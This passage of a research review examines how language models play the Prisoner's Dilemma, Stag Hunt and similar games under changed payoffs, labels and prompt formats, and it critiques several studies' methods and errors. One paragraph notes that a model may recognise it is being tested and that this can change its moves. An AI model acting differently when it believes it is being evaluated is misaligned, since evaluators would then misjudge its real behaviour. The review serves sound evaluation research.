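A model whose play changes a lot between conditions can look adaptive even if nothing relevant has changed. Replacing every payoff x with 2x + 1 tests for this. If a strategy earns an expected total of V in a match that lasts N rounds on average, it earns 2V + N with the new payoffs. N is the same for every strategy because the players' moves do not affect when the match ends, so the ranking of strategies does not change. At δ = 0.9, the expected total against tit-for-tat rises from 30 to 70 for always cooperating and from 14 to 38 for always defecting, so cooperation is still best. The threshold δ for cooperating with tit-for-tat also stays at (11 − 7) / (7 − 1) = 2/3.

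Multiplying every payoff by the same number gives a model that maximises points no reason to play differently, so a change in its play counts against the view that it computes its strategy. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. They multiplied the payoffs by ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000, and all five models changed how often they cooperated. The researchers point out that the prediction assumes an agent cares only about the stated payoffs. Their prompt also included a story about a criminal interrogation and told each player that it was cooperative or selfish, and neither of these scaled with the payoffs.

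Passing an invariance test proves little by itself, because a model that always defects will pass every one. Nie and colleagues therefore combined invariance tests with games the model had to solve. They trained a small Qwen model on solved games, then reordered the rows and columns of the payoff tables and shifted and rescaled the payoffs. These changes altered the quality of its answers by no more than 0.054 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also expanded games from three moves per player to twelve by adding moves that a good player would never choose. The trained model succeeded in 95 per cent of these, but in only 1 per cent of ordinary games with twelve moves. When the added moves had random payoffs, and so could matter, it succeeded in 6 per cent. The untrained model failed in all three conditions. The trained model could evidently ignore moves that didn't matter, which neither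 a familiar name nor a fixed habit would explain.

A large change in cooperation can also be a best response to different payoffs. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* includes a harsh version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting against a cooperator earns 7 points instead of 5. Two players who take turns exploiting each other then average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation. Against tit-for-tat, in a game known to last ten rounds, a best response is to cooperate in the odd rounds and defect in the even ones. This earns 3 + 5 × 7 = 38 points, while cooperating until the last round earns 34. A model that cooperated on 90 per cent of its moves in the standard version and 50 per cent in the harsh one could therefore be playing a best response to tit-for-tat in both.

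### Correct play that a model could have recalled

A model can respond correctly to a structural change because it has learned what people usually do in that situation. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) developed a general way to test for this. They took tasks that language models did well and created counterfactual versions, which changed an assumption behind each task but kept the method of solving it the same. For example, models had to add in base 9 instead of base 10, and judge whether a chess opening was legal when the knights and bishops had swapped starting positions.

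Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks and on altered versions of them. The models usually did better than chance on the altered versions but much worse than on the originals. Their accuracy in arithmetic sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. They also did better when the altered version was more common. For example, they added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap in arithmetic but didn't close it.

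A model may fail an altered task because it missed the new instruction, so the researchers paired each task with an easier comprehension check. For base 9, they asked which number comes next. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the equivalent check is to ask what a player earns by choosing Circle when the other chooses Square. A model that answers correctly but still plays badly understands the payoff table but doesn't use it well.

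Later researchers applied the same idea to games. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024) labelled the moves A and B in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) replaced the words in written game rules with random strings in one version and dictionary words in another. Using both is sensible because random strings may be hard to read and dictionary words have their own associations.

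New games provide a stronger test than disguised versions of old ones. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the outcome of 121 board games, most of them new variants of tic-tac-toe. For 78 of these, the researchers could estimate the result of perfect play. GPT-4's immediate answers accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in those results, and GPT-5's answers after reasoning accounted for 82 per cent. Predictions by people who had never played the games accounted for 62 per cent. Memory of particular games can't account for GPT-5's score, although the task was to judge the games, not to play them.

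Shadarevian and colleagues tested models on two-player card games with betting, generated by a program that randomly chose the deck, hand size, betting order and special rules. They selected 50 games and solved 27 exactly. In September 2026, they tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra against an opponent playing the equilibrium strategy, and 99.1 per cent of its moves were at least as good as any alternative. Because the games were new, it could not have memorised their solutions. Shadarevian and colleagues note that it could still have used general strategic knowledge from other games, which they intended to measure. Each match was a single deal in which one player's gain was the other's loss, so the result does not show how GPT-6 Astra would adjust its cooperation in a repeated game.

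Changing the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma can also show whether a model is following a remembered rule or calculating. Suppose it has learned to defect whenever a game is nearly over. Against tit-for-tat, with a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, that rule is right for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 but wrong for payoffs of 10, 9, 1 and 0. In the second case, defecting gains only 1 point at once and risks losing 8 or 9 in the next round, so cooperating is better whenever δ, the chance of another round, is above 1/9. At δ = 0.25, steady cooperation earns 12 points on average, alternating earns 10.67 and constant defection earns 10.33. A model that cooperated with these payoffs and defected with the usual ones would have to be responding to more than the game's length.

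But altered games are becoming part of training. *GIFT* (2026) trains models on the Prisoner's Dilemma and other classic games, with many wordings. It adds or subtracts 100 from every payoff, which doesn't change the best move, and reverses the sign of some tables, which makes cooperation the better move in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. A model trained this way might handle altered payoffs well because it has practised on them. Researchers testing a new model can't assume that a variant is unfamiliar just because it was unfamiliar to models in 2023.

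### Is the contrast a false one?

One objection to asking whether a model reasons or repeats what it has learned is that reasoning is learned too. A model learns a general method for comparing payoffs from training, just as an economics student learns it from a textbook. Evidence from inside models supports part of this objection. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained models on sums and other problems, some with wrong answers. The models memorised the wrong answers but still computed the correct ones internally. Interfering with the general mechanism for computing answers also disrupted the memorised ones, so recall and reasoning seem to share much of the same machinery.

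Wu and colleagues place reasoning and reciting on a continuum. Models that did better on the original tasks generally did better on the altered ones, which suggests that some of their skill carried over. Researchers can measure how far a learned method carries over. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) takes this approach by treating memorisation in reasoning tasks as poor performance outside the training data.

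This reply is enough for the question of whether models adapt. The rule "defect when the game is nearly over" and the comparison of expected totals are both learned, but only the comparison works with payoffs of 10, 9, 1 and 0. A model whose play stays close to the best response across many randomly drawn payoffs and game lengths has adapted in the sense that matters here, however it acquired the method. Measuring this takes many games, because a simple rule might work in any single one.

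### Common faults in the experiments

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested how prompt formatting affects play in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs. They told GPT-5.2 that it was a strategic player who wanted to maximise its payoff, and presented this same description as prose, a bulleted list or a table. Against a program that always cooperates, the model earned 2 points more per round with the table than with the prose. A player in that match earns 3 points for cooperating or 5 for defecting in each round, so the model must have cooperated almost always when given the prose and defected almost always, which is the best response, when given the table.

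The effect was very different when two copies of the model played each other. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, reports that GPT-5.2 cooperated on 98.2 per cent of its moves with the prose and 23.0 per cent with the bulleted list. The prose earned more in this case because both copies cooperated. The largest difference between any two formats was 77.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so a check on one model is little guide to how format affects another.

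Matches between copies of the same model can also exaggerate the effect of a surface feature such as format. For GPT-5.2, the gap between prose and bullets averaged 27.1 points against four fixed-strategy opponents and 75.2 when copies played each other. If a format makes one copy defect a little more, the other may retaliate, which widens the gap. Fixed-strategy opponents give a cleaner measure of how format affects the model's own choices.

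The rounds of a match aren't independent evidence, because each move depends on earlier ones. Suppose a model plays 30 matches of ten rounds and cooperates on half of its moves. If all 300 moves were independent, the standard error would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 300), or 2.9 percentage points. If the model made one choice at the start of each match and kept to it, there would be only 30 independent observations and the standard error would be 9.1 points. Ye and colleagues avoid the problem by treating each match as one observation. Han and colleagues resampled whole matches. They also corrected for a bias in comparing many conditions. Chance alone would produce a gap between the highest and lowest of ten cooperation rates, so they shuffled the payoff scales among the matches 2,000 times to see how large that gap would be.

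Some prompts leave the goal unclear. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* asked models to maximise their points, but also told them they were human decision-makers "with limited ability to compute optimal strategies". A model that played badly could have been following the second instruction. In Han and colleagues' study, the numbers were penalties, but the Arabic and Chinese prompts asked the model to maximise a reward. A model that took this as an instruction to seek the largest numbers would have chosen Option B every time, and the researchers would have counted that as cooperation.

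The same payoff table shows how easily people can misread payoffs too. Two players who choose Option A get 6 each, and two who choose Option B get 2 each. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 0 and the other gets 10. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) describes these numbers as gains, with 10 as the temptation to defect. That would make Option B defection, but the paper counts Option A as defection, which is correct only if the numbers are penalties. The mistake is probably in the description and not in the experiment, because the software used for the experiment presents the game with penalties. Anyone who relied on the description would mistake every cooperation rate for a defection rate.

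Other faults come from how prompts present the options and how researchers score the answers. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos gave away the answer in two of their four main games by stating the equilibrium in the prompt. Shuffling the options stops a preference for the first one from skewing average cooperation, but it can also hide that preference. A model that always picked the first option would cooperate 50 per cent of the time and look undecided, so researchers should report the results for each order separately. Ye and colleagues recorded an answer as defection if it was still unreadable after a retry, so the model would seem less cooperative if unfamiliar labels caused more unreadable answers.

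Finally, a model may recognise that it is taking a test. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* describes the Prisoner's Dilemma as "the most simple and classic social dilemma", so a model that defects in a single round may only be repeating the textbook answer. Removing the game's name isn't enough, since payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are a strong clue. Asking the model afterwards which game it played would show whether it recognised the game, but it could have done so and still worked out its moves. Recognition is a problem when it changes the model's moves, which researchers can check by comparing play in a recognisable game with play in a disguised one that has the same best response.

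## Changing the payoffs and wording of the Prisoner's Dilemma

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, varied payoffs and wording together. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 four single-round games, each set in five social situations, including a summit between heads of state, a meeting of two chief executives and a chat between friends. Each model played each of the 20 combinations 300 times.

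All four games used the payoffs 10, 5, 3 and 2, and differed only in which outcome earned which amount. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, they were Snowdrift (also called Chicken), where the best response is to do the opposite of what the other player does; the Stag Hunt, where the best response is to do the same; and Prisoner's Delight, where cooperating is always better.

GPT-3.5's choices depended more on the social setting than on the game, and it often defected even in Prisoner's Delight. When the researchers asked it to explain one of these defections, it wrote that 2 points was higher than 3. GPT-4 mostly followed the payoffs. It cooperated in the Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Delight and tended to defect in the other two games, except between friends, where it always cooperated. Llama 2 played each of the four games differently in three of the five settings, but the setting influenced its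 choices more than it influenced GPT-4's.

Lorè and Heydari conclude that GPT-4 sorted the games into two kinds and missed the finer differences. But two kinds may be enough for a player who knows nothing about the opponent to choose well. If the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, defecting in Snowdrift earns 6 points on average and cooperating earns 4. In the Stag Hunt, the averages are reversed. GPT-4's usual choice was the better one by this measure in all four games, but it could have made the same choices by picking whichever move could earn 10 points.

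Another reason the friends setting is hard to interpret is that the story may have changed GPT-4's goal. GPT-4 explained its cooperation there by writing that the ultimate goal was to benefit the friendship, and if that was its goal, cooperating was not a mistake.

### Turning the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt

*Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) made similar changes to a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for 16 rounds. The game paid 6 for defecting against a cooperator, 4 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection and 1 for cooperating with a defector. One version kept these payoffs but replaced the labels for Cooperate and Defect with those for Stag and Hare. Another kept the labels but used the payoffs of a Stag Hunt. A final version changed both the labels and the payoffs.

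In the Stag Hunt, hunting stag takes the place of cooperating, and hunting hare takes the place of defecting. With the row player's points first, the payoffs were:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 6, 6 | 1, 4 |
| **Hunt hare** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the other player hunts stag, a player earns 6 by hunting stag and 4 by hunting hare. If the other player hunts hare, hunting hare earns 2 and hunting stag earns 1. The best response is to match the other player, so the game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises: both hunt stag, or both hunt hare. Both players prefer the first, but a player who expects the other to hunt hare does better by hunting hare too.

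The Stag Hunt has the same payoffs as the Prisoner's Dilemma, except that the 6 and the 4 are swapped, so a player no longer gains by defecting against a cooperator. Georgousis and colleagues describe hare as the safer choice, and its worst result is indeed better, at 2 points compared with 1 for stag. But a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either would earn an average of 3.5 points from stag and 3 from hare. Hare is the better choice only if the chance that the other player hunts stag is below one in three.

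The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. They ran Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 with and without extended reasoning. They also varied the prompt, asking for a direct answer, step-by-step analysis or a comparison of several perspectives. In some matches, the model's move was the majority choice among three sampled answers.

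These are average scores over five matches per version, with two copies of a model playing each other using the direct prompt. Full cooperation earns 64 points under the original payoffs and 96 under the new ones. Full defection, or hunting hare throughout, earns 32 under either set of payoffs.

| Model | Original game | New labels | New payoffs | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
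| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with or without reasoning | 64.0 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Mistral Large | 61.4 | 52.6 | 66.2 | 96.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4 | 40.8 | 84.4 | 71.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning | 32.0 | 33.0 | 68.0 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.8 | 32.8 | 43.8 | 46.6 |

The captions for "new labels" and "both new" appear to be swapped in the paper's appendix, and the table here corrects this. Two copies cannot average more than 64 points with the original payoffs, yet the appendix lists 96 for the game captioned as having only new labels. The mistake also affects the appendix's claim that new labels made models more cooperative towards programmed opponents and slower to recognise them, because the results behind that claim come from games with Stag Hunt payoffs.

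The main conclusion about labels still holds with the captions corrected. Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3 almost always cooperated under either set of labels, while Mistral Large cooperated less under the new ones. Changing the payoffs exposed larger failures. DeepSeek R1 earned less than half of the available points in the Stag Hunt, and Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 4 also fell short of the maximum.

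### Which models responded to the payoffs?

Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3 had already cooperated in every round of the original game against copies of themselves. They earned more in the Stag Hunt because the same behaviour paid 6 points a round instead of 4. Georgousis and colleagues treat the scores of 96 as evidence that the best models noticed the new incentives and moved from defection to cooperation, but these three models didn't make that switch. Cooperation was sensible in both games, so these matches can't show whether the models would have changed their play if they needed to.

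The other models had room to change. These are their approximate cooperation rates in per cent against copies of themselves, averaged over the nine combinations of the player's prompt and the opponent's, without majority voting:

| Model | Original game | New labels | New payoffs | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 86 | 57 | 69 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28 | 18 | 44 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning | 12 | 7 | 67 | 72 |
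| DeepSeek R1 | 7 | 8 | 17 | 16 |

Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning behaved most like a model that adapts its strategy. New labels changed its cooperation rate by about 5 points, while new payoffs raised it by about 55 points with the old labels and 65 with the new ones. The paper groups this model with the weaker players because it scored poorly in the original game, but it responded to the change in payoffs far more than Claude 3.5 or Llama 3.3 did.

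Mistral Large, by contrast, cooperated less under the Stag Hunt payoffs when the options were labelled Cooperate and Defect, although those payoffs make cooperation more attractive. When the options were labelled Stag and Hare, the same payoffs made it cooperate much more. It cooperated most when the labels and payoffs came from the same well-known game, which suggests that it was partly recognising games rather than working them out. Stag and Hare are not neutral labels, because the Stag Hunt has its own literature, so this experiment differs from the one that replaced Cooperate and Defect with Circle and Square.

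A simpler explanation for Claude Sonnet 4's response is that it chose the move with the largest possible payoff. That payoff, 6, comes from defecting in the original game and from cooperating in the Stag Hunt, so a model following this rule would also switch. Stag Hunt payoffs of 6, 5, 4 and 1 would help distinguish the two explanations. Against a partner equally likely to choose either move, defecting would earn 4.5 points on average and cooperating 3.5, but a model following the rule would still cooperate.

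### Was it a mistake to defect?

In the original game, using the direct prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scored 32 points in all five matches, so both copies defected in every round. Georgousis and colleagues conclude that deeper reasoning does not necessarily improve strategic performance and may prevent models from reaching the outcome that is better for both. The scores support this conclusion, but the models did not necessarily reason badly.

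The models probably did not know that the game would last 16 rounds. The prompts in the paper describe a repeated game and show the earlier rounds, but they never give the total number. If both players know the total, backward induction from the last round leads them to defect in every round. This is a familiar defence of constant defection, but it does not apply to models that don't know which round is last.

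Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, however long the game lasts. Against a player who always defects, cooperating earns 1 point per round and defecting earns 2. Cooperation can also be part of an equilibrium if players expect the game to continue. With these payoffs, cooperating is a best response to tit-for-tat when the chance of another round is at least (6 − 4) / (4 − 1) = 2/3, which means an average game of at least three rounds. An average of more than three rounds would have been a reasonable assumption for a model given only the information that the game was repeated.

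A better criticism is that the two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 never tried to cooperate. Opening with cooperation would have lost 1 point against a constant defector, but gained 2 extra points in each later round with a partner willing to reciprocate. The model gave up a large possible gain to avoid a small risk. This was poor play for a model told to maximise its points, but it does not show that the model misunderstood the payoffs. DeepSeek R1's play is harder to defend, because it kept choosing the equivalent of hare in a stag hunt even when stag had become the better bet against an unknown partner.

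Results against the programmed opponents in the original game could not settle the matter, because none of those opponents rewarded cooperation. One always defected, and another alternated between the two moves. A third chose the best reply to the model's most frequent move so far. The fourth, which the paper calls a variant of tit-for-tat, chose the best reply to the model's latest move. Defecting is the best reply to either move in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the third and fourth opponents defected in every round after the first.

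Constant defection was therefore the best strategy against all four. With the direct prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning earned 32.0 of a possible 32 points against the constant defector and 63.4 of a possible 64 against the alternator. Claude 3.5 earned 29.8 and 54.2. Mistral Large clearly failed in this most familiar version of the game, cooperating in about half of its rounds against the constant defector and earning only 24.2 points.

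Georgousis and colleagues also measured how soon a model understood its opponent, but their measure overrates players that always defect. It records the round from which a model does at least as well as its opponent in 90 per cent of the remaining rounds. A player that always defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma never scores less than its opponent in a round, so the measure counts it as understanding every opponent from the first round.

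### Playing the programs in the Stag Hunt

The new payoffs changed how the programs played as well as the models' incentives. In the Stag Hunt, the best reply to stag is stag and the best reply to hare is hare, so the program that chose the best reply to its opponent's latest move actually became tit-for-tat. Models that looked perfect against their own copies showed a weakness against this program. Claude 3.5 played it twice with the step-by-step prompt and majority voting, and averaged 65.5 points with a standard deviation of 43.1, so its two scores must have been 96 and 35.

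The likely cause is the program's first move, which seems to have been random. When it opened with stag, both players hunted stag to the end. When it opened with hare, Claude 3.5 stopped hunting stag reliably and the two never settled into cooperation. If the model had hunted stag in every round, it would still have earned 91 points (1 in the first round and 6 in each of the other fifteen). It earned 56 fewer because it responded to one hare as if it were a betrayal in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

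Models also failed to make full use of the alternating program. In the original game, they could earn the maximum against it by always defecting, so they didn't need to notice the pattern. In the Stag Hunt, following the pattern earns 64 points, always hunting stag earns 56 and always hunting hare earns 48. With the labels for Cooperate and Defect, no model averaged more than 58 under any prompt, and most averages were close to 50.

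Some low scores in the Stag Hunt don't show that a model misunderstood the game. The program that had always defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma was designed to play the equilibrium of a single round, and its opponents' scores suggest that in the Stag Hunt it chose at random, hunting stag a third of the time. If so, every strategy against it has the same expected total, 42.7 points over 16 rounds. Most models scored in the high thirties or forties against it.

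Georgousis and colleagues made similar changes to Rock-Paper-Scissors, played over 24 rounds. When they reversed which move beats which, Claude 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 played about as well as before, while Mistral Large and, to a lesser extent, DeepSeek R1 became less consistent. In another version, Paper's win over Rock counted three times as much as the other wins. The equilibrium is then to play Scissors 60 per cent of the time and Rock and Paper 20 per cent each, because Scissors is never part of the high-stakes match between Paper and Rock. Georgousis and colleagues wrongly expect good players to favour the moves with higher rewards. Many models continued to play all three moves about equally, so an opponent who always played Paper would gain an average of two thirds of a point per round.

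### Multiplying every payoff

Several studies have tested whether models play the same way when every payoff is multiplied by the same number. They used FAIRGAME, a software framework that runs games between language models in different languages. Its Prisoner's Dilemma uses penalties. Each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate by choosing Option B, or 6 if both defect by choosing Option A. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets 10.

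In December 2025, Huynh and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in English and Vietnamese, with these penalties multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. They reported more defection with the smallest penalties and broadly similar results at the other two scales, but the models differed. GPT-4o became more selfish as the penalties shrank, while Mistral Large tended to defect more as they grew.

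Huynh and colleagues suspected that Claude 3.5 Haiku defected when playing in Vietnamese with the smallest penalties because it misread the numbers and maximised its penalties. This explanation does not fit the game as they describe it. Option B always gives a player a larger penalty than Option A (10 against 6, or 2 against 0), so a model seeking large penalties would have cooperated.

The explanation would work with the paper's printed payoff table for the 0.1 scale, where the two unequal outcomes are swapped. Option A is then worse for the player whatever the opponent does, and the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. The table may just contain a misprint, but if the models played the game as printed, the experiment changed the best move as well as the scale.

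*More at Stake* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, January 2026) extended the test to French, Arabic and Mandarin Chinese, for a total of 1,800 games. The models were told that each game would last ten rounds. As the scale rose from 0.1 to 10, the share of players whose moves resembled constant defection fell by about half. Models that received low penalties in English often received high ones in Vietnamese, and vice versa.

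*More at Stake* presents the extra defection at low stakes as agreeing with game theory. The later and larger study by Han and colleagues corrects this. Classical theory predicts no change at all, and in their simulations of evolving populations, it was larger payoffs that favoured constant defectors. These are the lowest and highest cooperation rates that each model reached across the study's ten scales, in per cent:

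| Model | Lowest | Highest | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1 | 45.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9 | 49.4 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2 | 87.2 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 68.0 | 24.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 91.0 | 63.6 |

Grok 4.20 mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and nearly always cooperated at ordinary scales. GPT-5.4 Nano also became more cooperative as the numbers grew, but Qwen3 became slightly less cooperative. Because the models moved in different directions, the pooled rate changed by only 15.4 points, which hides much of the effect. The size of the effect also depended on language and was largest in English for four of the five models.

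### Did the models know which numbers were good?

In the study by Han and colleagues, some models did the opposite of what their assigned personality called for. This table shows how many percentage points more often each model cooperated when told to be cooperative than when told to be selfish:

| Model | Scales of 0.1 and below | Scales of 0.25 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
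| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |

With the smallest penalties, Qwen3 must have cooperated more than 91 per cent of the time when told to be selfish, and less than 9 per cent when told to be cooperative. Han and colleagues do not identify the cause, but a model that mistook the penalties for rewards would behave this way. If the numbers were rewards, Option B would always earn a player more than Option A, so B would be the selfish choice. Two players would get 6 each if both chose A but only 2 each if both chose B, so A would be the cooperative choice. The model would then be following its instructions, but the researchers would record its selfish moves as cooperative and its cooperative moves as selfish.

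The same mistake could explain why, at the smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish. The models may be less likely to interpret a penalty of 0.06 as a prison sentence than a penalty of 6. The conflicting instructions in the Arabic and Chinese prompts would have encouraged the mistake, but they can't be the whole explanation because English was usually the most sensitive language. Asking each model to choose between a result of 2 and a result of 6, at every scale and in every language, would test for the mistake directly.

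Han and colleagues offer four other explanations. The unchanging story and personality may matter more when the payoff numbers are small. Models may process decimals differently from whole numbers. Each company's later training may have given its models different habits. Models may also have learned a distorted version of how people respond to higher stakes. The study was not designed to test these explanations separately.

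Most of the changes occurred at a scale of 1 or below, where all the prison sentences fit within an ordinary lifetime, so human lifespan doesn't explain them. Lifespan would be a good reason to treat some larger scales differently. At a scale of 1,000, the penalties for mutual cooperation and mutual defection become 2,000 and 6,000 years, and a prisoner would have little reason to care about the difference.

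Sensitivity to the scale of the payoffs is therefore evidence that these models did not work out their moves from the payoffs. Changing the scale did not change the best move, so the phrase "incentive-sensitive" in the first two FAIRGAME papers wrongly suggests that this sensitivity is adaptation to incentives. The models may still have adapted in other experiments, since a model can misjudge small decimals and still notice that a game has a different structure. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 changed by less than 10 points, but Qwen3's change is small because it averages players told to be selfish with players told to be cooperative, who behaved in opposite ways.

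### Numbers as part of the wording

These experiments make it harder to treat labels as a game's wording and payoffs as its structure, because payoffs are also text and a model may respond to how large the numbers look. A change in play after a change in payoffs is good evidence of adaptation only if the same model plays the same way when the numbers change but the best move doesn't.

Georgousis and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using the same four numbers in both games, as Lorè and Heydari had done. The size of the numbers therefore can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated so much more in the Stag Hunt, and the labels made little difference when it reasoned first. It must have responded to which outcomes earned which amounts, even if it followed a simple rule. This is stronger evidence of adaptation than the perfect scores of Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.3, which hardly changed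 how they played against copies of themselves.

The effect of wording also depended on the payoffs. The labels for Stag and Hare made Mistral Large less cooperative in a Prisoner's Dilemma but more cooperative in a Stag Hunt. The model both responded to the payoffs and recognized familiar games, and a test that changed only the payoffs or only the wording would have missed this.

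## Whether models work out who they are playing and act on it

The best strategy in a long Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the opponent. A player that doesn't know which program it faces has to infer this from the opponent's moves, then choose a strategy that works against that program. Models can fail at either step, and their scores alone rarely show which step went wrong.

### Early tests with GPT-4 and Llama

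Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-4 play ten-round games against simple programs, with the moves labelled F and J. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector earned 10 points, two cooperators 8 each, two defectors 5 each and a lone cooperator nothing. One program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, then defected for the rest of the game.

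After the program defected once, GPT-4 defected in all nine remaining rounds. Akata and colleagues call this unforgiving, and it did lower the pair's combined score. But the program cooperated in those rounds whatever GPT-4 did, so GPT-4 earned 9 × 10 = 90 points by defecting, when cooperating would have earned it 9 × 8 = 72. GPT-4 may have recognised that the program wouldn't retaliate, or it may have been playing grim trigger, a fixed rule of always defecting after an opponent's first defection. The fixed rule seems more likely, because GPT-4 played the same way in the last round and when the researchers varied the chance of another round. However, it started cooperating again when the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes.

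In a different game, the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 could predict its partner's moves but did not always act on its predictions. Players earn nothing unless they choose the same option. One option gave GPT-4 10 points and its partner 7, and the other reversed those amounts. The partner alternated between the two, but GPT-4 always chose the option that gave it more points, and earned 50 out of a possible 85. Yet when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move, its predictions were correct from the fifth round onwards. When it had to make that prediction before choosing, it began to alternate too.

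GPT-4 normally had to answer with a single letter, so asking it for a prediction also gave it room to reason before choosing. Asking for a prediction first also helped in games with people. Among 195 participants, those who played with the version that predicted first matched its choices more often in the Battle of the Sexes and reached mutual cooperation slightly more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

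In *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024), Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100-round games against programs that cooperated at random, with a probability set anywhere from 0 to 1. All three models cooperated more when the opponent did. This apparent adaptation lowered their scores, because the programs' choices didn't depend on the models' moves, so defection was the best response at every setting.

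Llama 3 cooperated almost every time when the opponent always cooperated, and on fewer than 30 per cent of its moves otherwise. Fontana and colleagues consider this the most strategic of the three patterns, but grim trigger would produce the same pattern without estimating anything about the opponent. Over 100 rounds, grim trigger cooperates every time against an opponent that never defects, but only about 10 times against one that cooperates 90 per cent of the time, because that opponent first defects in the tenth round on average. Fontana and colleagues also matched Llama 3 to grim trigger when they compared its play with known strategies.

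### Do models notice when an opponent changes strategy?

A player that has worked out its opponent should change its play soon after the opponent changes strategy. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) first ran language models in a tournament with 240 classic strategies. They then tested whether the models adapt this way by replacing one programmed opponent with another halfway through some games.

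Their paper contradicts itself about whether models adapt as fast as people. In the abstract, they write that models respond to the switch within a few rounds, "rivaling or surpassing human adaptability". In the introduction, they write that models adapt more slowly than people and mention a difference of 24.5 rounds. Their only table comparing the two agrees with the abstract. After a switch, the best model recovered in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4. No difference in that table is close to 24.5 rounds.

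The data don't show whether models adapt faster than people. Only ten people took part, although the paper's checklist states that the research used no human subjects. Singh and colleagues don't name the model or explain the margins of 0.6 and 1.1 rounds on the two averages. If these are standard errors, the difference of 1.7 rounds could easily be due to chance.

The recovery-time measure is also unclear. The table gives recovery times even for opponents that never changed strategy. Singh and colleagues say the model's cooperation fell and then recovered when an opponent switched from cooperating to defecting, but a player facing constant defection should not go back to cooperating. A short recovery time could therefore mean that the model quickly returned to the wrong strategy.

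The scores are also hard to reconcile with the moves. The table gives a score of 4.25 for a model that cooperates on 81.4 per cent of its moves. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, such a player can average at most 0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 5 = 3.37 points a round, even if its opponent always cooperates.

### Following a model's beliefs sentence by sentence

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (November 2026), Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube tracked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's choice of move and its belief about the opponent as it reasoned. The model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five programs: always cooperate, always defect, random, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. In the prompt, they told the model that its opponent was fixed, but not which rule it followed. The prompt also gave the usual payoffs and a 70 per cent chance of another round, called the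 moves Cooperate and Defect, and showed only the last ten rounds.

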